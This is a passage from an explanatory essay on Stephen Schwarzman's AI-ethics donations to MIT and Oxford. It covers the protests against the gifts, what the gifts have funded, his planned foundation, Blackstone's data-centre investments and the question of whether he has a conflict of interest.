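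Nothing in these statements is about AI wiping out humanity, despite the Independent's headline. He was talking about unemployment, disorder and misuse.

He gave both reasons in a January 2019 Washington Post op-ed, *Can we make artificial intelligence ethical?* He wrote that the country "must remain the lead player in AI" and also ensure that AI "has the right impact" (Schwarzman, 2019). He argued that companies should address biased algorithms, privacy and their employees' fears about jobs, and should tell customers when they are using AI. He asked what would happen to the at least 3.5 million people in trucking once vehicles could drive themselves, and called for new opportunities for them. He wanted universities to do much of the thinking, because they are insulated from short-term market pressure, and the federal government to spend much more on AI research.

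The Oxford gift is the better evidence that he meant the second reason, because someone who cared only about the United States beating China would have had little reason to fund philosophers in Britain.

### Can a country race and be careful at once?

Schwarzman thought that caution about the ethics of AI would help the United States stay ahead. He made the argument most fully to Fridman in *Stephen Schwarzman*, a podcast interview from early 2020. Research that does visible harm, he said, makes the public hostile. Governments then regulate harshly, promising work stops, and "you've sort of lost the game" in science and innovation. He also hoped that investment would give America a leading voice in shaping AI, and a country with few researchers does have little influence over how others build it. Some of the same people can help with both ethics and competitiveness. An engineer who understands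 how a hiring algorithm discriminates is useful to a company that wants to sell a better one and to a regulator who wants to ban the bad one.

But he also believed that speed was part of the danger. He told the Associated Press that AI could destabilise society "if it happens too fast", and an arms race among universities and a Sputnik-style government programme would both make it happen faster. In Fox Business' *Blackstone CEO*, he said that governments, university ethicists and companies should together "referee what gets introduced, when it gets introduced, how it gets introduced". Such referees must sometimes hold back a useful product, which anyone afraid of coming second will find hard to accept. The argument about public hostility doesn't resolve this conflict, because hostility gives a country reason to avoid only those harms that people notice and blame on AI. A gradual loss of jobs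 might not provoke much of a reaction until it was too late.

His answer was that China would have to slow down too. He told Fox Business that its government fears unemployed people in the streets and would step in if AI put too many out of work. He added that large Chinese institutions had already approached Western ones about how to control the technology. If both countries hold back, neither has to lose. But a fear of unrest gives Beijing a reason to restrict only AI that replaces workers at home, not technology that could break an enemy's codes or shut down its electricity grid. Those were among the dangers he had described to Forbes when he explained why the United States needed to catch up.

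His two aims were reasonably compatible in the work he funded, since hiring professors and teaching students about ethics does not oblige anyone to release a product early. The aims conflict when companies and governments decide how fast to adopt AI, and his gifts gave neither university any power over those decisions.

### Protests at MIT

The first objections to the MIT gift concerned ties to Saudi Arabia. A Saudi team had killed the journalist Jamal Khashoggi on 2 October 2018, thirteen days before the gift was announced. An online petition, *Remove Stephen Schwarzman's name from MIT's new college of computing*, cited Schwarzman's and MIT's links to the Saudi crown prince.

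In February 2019, as MIT prepared a three-day celebration to launch the college, 18 students, staff, professors and alumni published an open letter in The Tech, *Celebrating war criminals at MIT’s ‘ethical’ College of Computing* (2019). They objected that Schwarzman had advised Trump, that Blackstone had spent millions opposing an affordable housing measure in California, and that he had hosted the crown prince after the Saudi government invested $20 billion with the firm. They asked how a college that took such money could be serious about ethics. They wanted MIT to cancel the celebration and apologise for inviting Henry Kissinger to speak, and they called for a boycott if the event went ahead. The Yale Daily News reported that people at MIT wanted the university to return the gift and rename the college, but the letter did not demand either.

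The celebration went ahead, and on 28 February protesters gathered outside with a one-storey inflatable missile labelled "complicit". About 150 people were there at the protest's peak and about 300 came in all, according to The Tech's *Protesters gather against College of Computing celebration* (2019). Speakers accused Schwarzman of profiting from the 2008 housing crisis, because Blackstone had bought foreclosed homes after the crash and rented them out. But much of the anger was about Kissinger and military research. A related petition with 157 signatures demanded that the college take no money from the defence industry and that MIT withdraw the appointment of the college's dean, Dan Huttenlocher, who sat on Amazon's board.

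*Schwarzman College at MIT Spurs Outcry by Students, Faculty* (Kary, 2019) reported replies from Blackstone and MIT, neither of which addressed the specific charges. Blackstone said that developing AI responsibly "should transcend politics" and that Schwarzman was proud to support open discussion of it. MIT's provost, Martin Schmidt, called the launch a historic moment and a chance to consider the most important questions about AI. A writer in the MIT Faculty Newsletter (2019) then criticised MIT's proposed new process for reviewing outside money. The process singled out China, Russia and Saudi Arabia as high-risk but no companies, and the writer gave Blackstone as an example of what it left out.

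Others worried about how much say a donor giving this much would have. Inside Philanthropy's *For a University and a Top Billionaire Donor, a Huge Bet* (2018) described the long list of demands Schwarzman had made of his old high school that spring, but found no sign of similar demands at MIT.

### The open letter at Oxford

Organised opposition at Oxford came three months after the announcement, in a September 2019 open letter that described the centre as "built with the proceeds of the exploitation and disenfranchisement of vulnerable people". The letter had 42 signatories at first, according to Cherwell, an Oxford student newspaper, and more than 100 by November.

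The fullest statement of the case against the gift came from a member of one of the groups that had signed the letter. Jacob (2019), in *Too Close for Comfort*, went through Blackstone's record and printed the firm's replies:

| Charge | Blackstone's reply |
|---|---|
| A UN expert on housing, Leilani Farha, said that the firm's approach to housing harmed people's right to a decent home. Tenants of Invitation Homes, a company it created, complained of mould, leaks and unfair late fees. | Farha's claims contained factual errors. The firm held itself to the highest standards, and its money and expertise helped to relieve a shortage of housing. |
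| The Intercept, a news site, said that two Blackstone companies had helped to clear Amazon rainforest for a road to their shipping terminal. | The firm had no stake in the road. The terminal reduced carbon emissions by moving freight from trucks to boats. |

Jacob checked the second reply against an assessment by the World Bank's investment arm. The assessment supported Blackstone on emissions from boats but found that the port was likely to speed up the conversion of natural habitat into farmland. The firm's reply was therefore incomplete, though this finding does not prove the charge about the road.

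His complaints about Oxford's conduct are harder to answer. The university negotiated the gift under a non-disclosure agreement and announced it three days before the end of the academic year, without first consulting the faculty. Oxford said that the gift had passed "rigorous due diligence procedures", but refused to publish its donations committee's findings, on the grounds that this would put off future donors and harm its commercial interests. Richardson asked whether critics really wanted Oxford to turn down "the biggest gift in modern times", and told Cherwell that the university had to raise more from donors to compete with far richer American universities. That is a good reason to want the money, but it does not explain why Oxford would not show the people who would work in the building how it had judged Schwarzman.

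The signatories also accused Oxford of "already cleaving to Schwarzman's preferences", the Yale Daily News reported. He had indeed shaped the project by asking for a bigger building and proposing an institute that Oxford had not planned. But choosing what scholars study is a much weaker influence than interfering with their conclusions, and the signatories had no research to cite yet because the institute had not begun its work.

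## What came of the gifts, and what has he done about AI since?

MIT and Oxford have now built most of what Schwarzman's gifts were meant to pay for. Di Mento reports in *Can a $350 Million Gift Change AI’s Trajectory?* that MIT finished raising the $1 billion for its College of Computing. MIT opened the college's building in 2024, two years later than planned, and Oxford opened its humanities centre in October 2025. It is much less clear whether any of this has changed how companies build AI or how governments regulate it.

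### Hiring and ethics grants at MIT

MIT has filled 20 of the 25 new faculty posts that the college shares with other departments, according to the MIT Schwarzman College of Computing. Progress on the college's own 25 new posts is harder to measure because the college counts hires into those posts together with hires into existing ones. By June 2024 it had made 50 such hires, including some who had yet to start (MIT Schwarzman College of Computing, 2024). It added 11 in 2025, according to MIT SHASS's *MIT Schwarzman College of Computing welcomes 11 new faculty for 2025*, and has announced seven more for 2026. That makes 68 people, some of whom MIT would have hired without the gift.

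The shared posts are the more unusual part of the plan. MIT News quotes Dan Huttenlocher, whom protesters in 2019 wanted removed as dean, as arguing that keeping experts in separate departments "won't work when AI is expected to touch nearly every part of people's lives".

A programme called Social and Ethical Responsibilities of Computing (SERC) works on the concerns Schwarzman has about AI. Among other things, it gives MIT researchers small grants to start new projects. It funded 16 projects in its first round (Park 2024, *Inaugural SERC seed grants aim to advance ethical and responsible computing practices*) and eight in its second (Diehl 2025, *Second round of SERC seed grants awarded to MIT scholars*). In August 2026 it chose another eight from more than 70 proposals (Diehl 2026, *SERC awards third round of seed grants to MIT researchers*).

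The latest projects cover a wide range of problems:

- Chuchu Fan is working on a way to audit AI systems that advise on high-stakes decisions before anyone puts them to use.
- Dylan Hadfield-Menell is developing an AI tool to help people write a model specification together. A model specification is a document that sets out how an AI model should behave.
- Erin Kelly wants to give frontline health workers a say when their employers adopt AI.
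- Tobias Salz is studying whether a market for AI companies' access to websites could keep the open web alive.

Each of these projects bears on how people build or use AI, but the sums are small. Each project receives up to $92,000, so all eight will cost at most $736,000, or about 0.2% of what Schwarzman gave. SERC has other costs, so this figure does not cover everything MIT spends on ethics. Still, it suggests that the programme could fund many more projects if MIT gave it a larger share of the money.

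### The building and the institute at Oxford

Schwarzman added £25 million to his Oxford gift in March 2022, when the city council approved the building, bringing his total to £175 million, according to the University of Oxford. The total had reached £185 million by the time the centre opened to staff and students on 13 October 2025, the University of Oxford (2025) announced.

King Charles III formally opened the centre in July 2026. It is Oxford's largest-ever building project, according to the University of Oxford's *His Majesty The King officially opens the Schwarzman Centre for the Humanities* (2026). Seven humanities faculties have moved in, along with the Institute for Ethics in AI and the Oxford Internet Institute, which studies the internet's effects on society. The public can attend concerts, plays and exhibitions there.

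The protests have faded but not entirely ended. A classics student told the news agency AFP, "I can't say I'm thrilled about it," but added that she benefited from the building. *New Oxford academic centre symbolises UKs big donor era*, the article in The Standard that quotes her, also explains that universities court donors like Schwarzman because the British government has cut funding for higher education. In March 2026 the hedge fund manager Chris Rokos announced a gift of £190 million to Cambridge, larger than Schwarzman's to Oxford.

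The Institute for Ethics in AI is a small part of all this. Its *Institute team* page lists 15 academics at postdoctoral level or above, eight graduate scholars and nine administrative staff. Some of the academics hold joint posts with other parts of the university. The director is Edward Harcourt, a philosopher who works on ethics and the mind. The institute first appointed him on an interim basis for 12 months.

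The institute is part of a philosophy faculty, and much of its research is philosophical. Carissa Véliz writes about privacy, and Raphaël Millière studies what AI systems can and cannot understand. David Storrs-Fox asks who is morally responsible when people and AI agents act together as a group. The institute also has lawyers, including Ignacio Cofone, who works on how the law should treat harm from AI that causes the victim no loss of money or property.

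The institute's most practical work has been on social care, or help for people who are old, ill or disabled. Its director of research, Caroline Green, leads a project on how carers should use generative AI. In March 2025 the project brought 150 people to Oxford, including care workers' representatives, technologists and people who had received care. The minister for social care spoke, and Green led a white paper that followed. Two months later the peer Beeban Kidron hosted the institute's workshop on copyright and AI at Westminster, according to the Institute for Ethics in AI.

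In addition to Schwarzman's gift, the Oxford institute receives money from the Cosmos Institute, founded by the AI entrepreneur Brendan McCord. This money funds the Oxford institute's Human-Centered AI Lab, where philosophers and programmers try to turn philosophical ideas into open-source software. Daily Nous' *New “Human-Centered AI Lab” at Oxford* (2024) reported that the lab's director, Philipp Koralus, holds a chair named after McCord. Schwarzman's gift may have helped attract this money by giving McCord an existing institute to add to.

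### Has any of this changed AI?

The social care project comes closest to influencing government. A minister's speech and a white paper show that officials were willing to listen, but not that anyone changed a rule or bought a different product as a result. The institute doesn't claim that they did in its account of the project. Nigel Shadbolt, who designed the institute, sits on the council that advises the British prime minister on science and technology, but he was already a prominent technology adviser before Schwarzman donated to Oxford.

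At MIT the main effect, if there is one, will come through students. A graduate who learned to ask who might be hurt by a product may later raise the question at a company that builds AI. This is a sensible but slow way to influence an industry, and nobody can yet tell how much it has achieved. OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, before MIT had finished its building, and the companies that have led AI since then did not need either university's approval.

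When the Oxford centre opened, Schwarzman said that the pace of change since 2019 "has only made those questions more urgent", according to the University of Oxford's *Stephen A. Schwarzman Centre for the Humanities opens in Oxford*.

### The Giving Pledge and Washington

In 2020 Schwarzman signed the Giving Pledge, a public promise by very rich people to give away most of their wealth. In his letter he described an "urgent need to ensure our society is prepared for the changes to come" from AI. He said this was why he had funded two large programmes that both "incorporate a focus on AI's ethical and policy considerations", as Lake (2026) quotes him in *Stephen Schwarzman’s grandfather inspired the Blackstone billionaire’s philanthropy*.

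The pledge is not binding. More than 250 people have signed it, and in July 2025 the Institute for Policy Studies, a left-leaning American think tank, found that 110 of the American signatories were still billionaires. This is weaker evidence of broken promises than it may seem, because signatories can wait until they die to give. Schwarzman has given a little over $1 billion so far and is worth about $45 billion. To keep his promise, he or his estate will have to give away more than twenty times as much as he has already.

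He has also tried to influence policy directly. He sits on the advisory council of Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, and he lobbied privately for the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which provided about $52 billion for US computer chip manufacturing and research. The law fits his earlier calls for more federal spending on technology. It is hard to say what difference he made, because many companies and security hawks in both parties also wanted the law, and private lobbying leaves little public trace.

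His public position has changed little. After ChatGPT came out, he told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that the good parts of AI would probably turn out better than people imagined, but that "we can't just let things happen".

### A much larger foundation, mostly after his death

Schwarzman's next step could be far bigger than his gifts to MIT and Oxford. In February 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported on documents outlining a plan to make the Stephen A. Schwarzman Foundation one of the ten largest in the United States, with a focus on AI and education. The foundation had $65 million in assets in 2024. Lake (2026) reports in *Blackstone mogul warned of ‘urgent need’ for AI preparedness* that Schwarzman intends to leave it a "substantial majority" of his fortune when he dies. Neither Blackstone nor the foundation answered Fortune's questions about the plan.

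Lake compares the future foundation with the Gates Foundation ($83.3 billion) and the Wellcome Foundation ($47 billion). Lake assumes that Schwarzman will give away 99% of his wealth, "as the Giving Pledge suggests", but signatories commit only to giving away more than half. Half of the $47.8 billion he was worth at the time would be about $24 billion, still enough to make the foundation one of the largest in the country.

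American law requires private foundations to pay out roughly 5% of their assets each year. For a foundation with $65 million, that is a little over $3 million. For one with $24 billion, it would be about $1.2 billion, more than Schwarzman has given in his life.

He has not publicly explained why most of the money must wait. The most likely reason is that nearly all his wealth is in Blackstone shares. If he gave most of them away now, he would lose most of his dividends and much of his influence over a company he still runs. He also has little tax incentive to hurry, because charitable bequests are exempt from American estate tax.

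The delay fits badly with his warnings that society urgently needs to prepare for AI to put people out of work. He is 79 and could live another twenty years. By then the disruption he described may be over, and the foundation would be dealing with its results. He can still make large gifts before then, as he did at MIT, but the plan as reported holds most of the money until after his death.

The foundation's most visible step so far has been hiring an executive director, Melissa Román Burch, who started in January 2026. She had been chief operating officer of New York City's Economic Development Corporation, where she oversaw 64 million square feet of property, and had earlier worked on the campus of Cornell Tech, a graduate school for applied science in New York. The Stephen A. Schwarzman Foundation (2025) announced no new grants with her appointment, though Schwarzman spoke of building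 "new initiatives".

Commercial Observer's *Melissa Román Burch Exiting New York EDC to Run Schwarzman Foundation* describes her career of more than 20 years in commercial property and mentions no work on AI. Her experience would suit a foundation that plans to build more campuses and centres, the kind of project Schwarzman has usually funded. If the foundation wants to fund AI research directly, she will need colleagues who know the field.

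### Blackstone's investments in AI

While the universities were hiring and building, Blackstone became one of the largest investors in the equipment that AI runs on. *Blackstone går all in på AI* (Stenlund, 2026) values its data centres at about $200 billion. *The Hater's Guide To Blackstone* (Zitron, 2026) gives a figure of $275 billion, which includes other digital infrastructure. This is mostly money that Blackstone has borrowed or invests for clients, and only a small part belongs to Schwarzman.

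The large investments came after his main gifts:

| Year | Schwarzman's gifts for AI, or for projects that include it | Blackstone's AI investments |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | $5 million to Harvard Business School and $350 million to MIT | |
| 2019 | £150 million to Oxford | |
| 2021 | | $10 billion purchase of a data-centre company |
| 2022 | £25 million more to Oxford | |
| 2023 | | Part of a $2.3 billion loan to CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing |
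| By 2025 | £10 million more to Oxford | |
| 2026 | | $5 billion of equity in a computing venture with Google |

The Google venture rents out computing on Google's AI chips. Blackstone's initial stake, reported by 中金在线's *资管巨头黑石总裁Jon Gray：我们正在加大对AI全生态链的投资* (2026), is about fourteen times what Schwarzman gave MIT. Blackstone has also invested in OpenAI and Anthropic, finances chip purchases, and has a consulting venture, Ode, that sells businesses help with AI.

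Jon Gray, Blackstone's president, leads this effort. He told a trade weekly in September 2026 that AI was the opposite of a bubble, because customers already wanted more computing power than anyone could supply. He said nobody was building a one-gigawatt data centre in the hope that customers would turn up, but conceded that some companies would fail and some valuations would prove too high, according to The Brussels Times' *AI investments are anything but a bubble, says Blackstone boss* (2026).

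Zitron, a persistent critic of the AI industry, thinks Blackstone is lending to businesses that may never cover their costs. He points out that CoreWeave had only $16 million in revenue around the time of its loan. Gray's argument shows current demand for computing, but not that AI companies will earn enough to keep paying for it over the life of a data centre, which is what matters to a lender.

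Schwarzman has been a little more cautious than Gray. In a Bloomberg interview broadcast in October 2026, he said returns on AI infrastructure would take time and not all early investors would last, according to 星島頭條's *馬雲11年前巴士上一席話 啟發黑石創辦人押注AI 斥百億美元布局數據中心* (2026).

He also traced Blackstone's AI investments to his 2015 bus ride with Jack Ma, and admitted that he had no idea at the time what Ma was talking about, as 金融界's *黑石CEO揭秘AI投资转折点* (2026) reported. He had told the same story in 2019 to explain his gifts.

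### Does he have a conflict of interest?

Schwarzman profits from the technology whose ethics he funds. He owns about a fifth of Blackstone, so he gains when its data centres and AI shares do well. The important question is whether this has affected the gifts or the research.

Schwarzman had committed all the money for MIT and £150 million of the £185 million for Oxford before Blackstone bought its data-centre company in 2021. It is hard to believe that he funded an ethics institute in 2019 to protect investments that Blackstone had not yet made. But by his own account, his giving and those investments grew out of the same conversation, and he gave Oxford another £35 million once Blackstone was heavily invested.

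An Oxford spokesperson told the student newspaper Cherwell in 2025 that donors "have no influence over how academics carry out their research" or over their conclusions, and that a committee reviews all significant new gifts. Cherwell's *King Charles III inaugurates the Schwarzman Centre* (2026) repeats the statement. The claim comes from an interested party and does not cover the choice of what to study, which Schwarzman had already influenced by proposing the institute.

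The research is better evidence, and at MIT it is reassuring, because a programme trying to please Schwarzman would probably have chosen other subjects. Two of the eight projects that SERC chose in August 2026 are about data centres. Noelle Selin is studying their social and ecological effects, and Jason Jackson is studying how the communities that bear the burdens of AI infrastructure could have a say in governing it. According to MIT Schwarzman College of Computing's *SERC Projects, 2026-2027*, a student group for 2026–27 is studying what the growing authority of technology companies means for their relations with governments.

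There is less evidence at Oxford, where none of the academics on the institute's staff page lists data centres or the financing of AI as a subject. Caution could explain this, but so could their fields, since philosophers and lawyers have plenty of other questions to work on and few would have chosen data centres under any donor.

The gifts could help Blackstone even if nobody at either university ever did Schwarzman a favour. If he is right that visible harm from AI leads to harsh regulation, good work on ethics makes AI safer to invest in. That benefit is no reason to distrust the work, since the public gains too. Blackstone's interests and the public's conflict when the right answer is to build less or to wait. In July 2026 New York State stopped issuing permits for large new data centres for a year, a decision an ethicist might well think was right. Gray cited it among the constraints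 holding back supply.

The planned foundation creates a more serious conflict of interest than the gifts already made. Schwarzman would find it hard to take back the money he has given or promised to MIT and Oxford. But both universities are obvious candidates for grants from the foundation, which may one day spend more than $1 billion a year on AI and education. Their leaders now have a reason to stay on good terms with him and the people who will run it, and researchers may avoid awkward subjects without being asked to. Publishing gift agreements would let outsiders see what a donor had asked for, but it would not remove that pressure.
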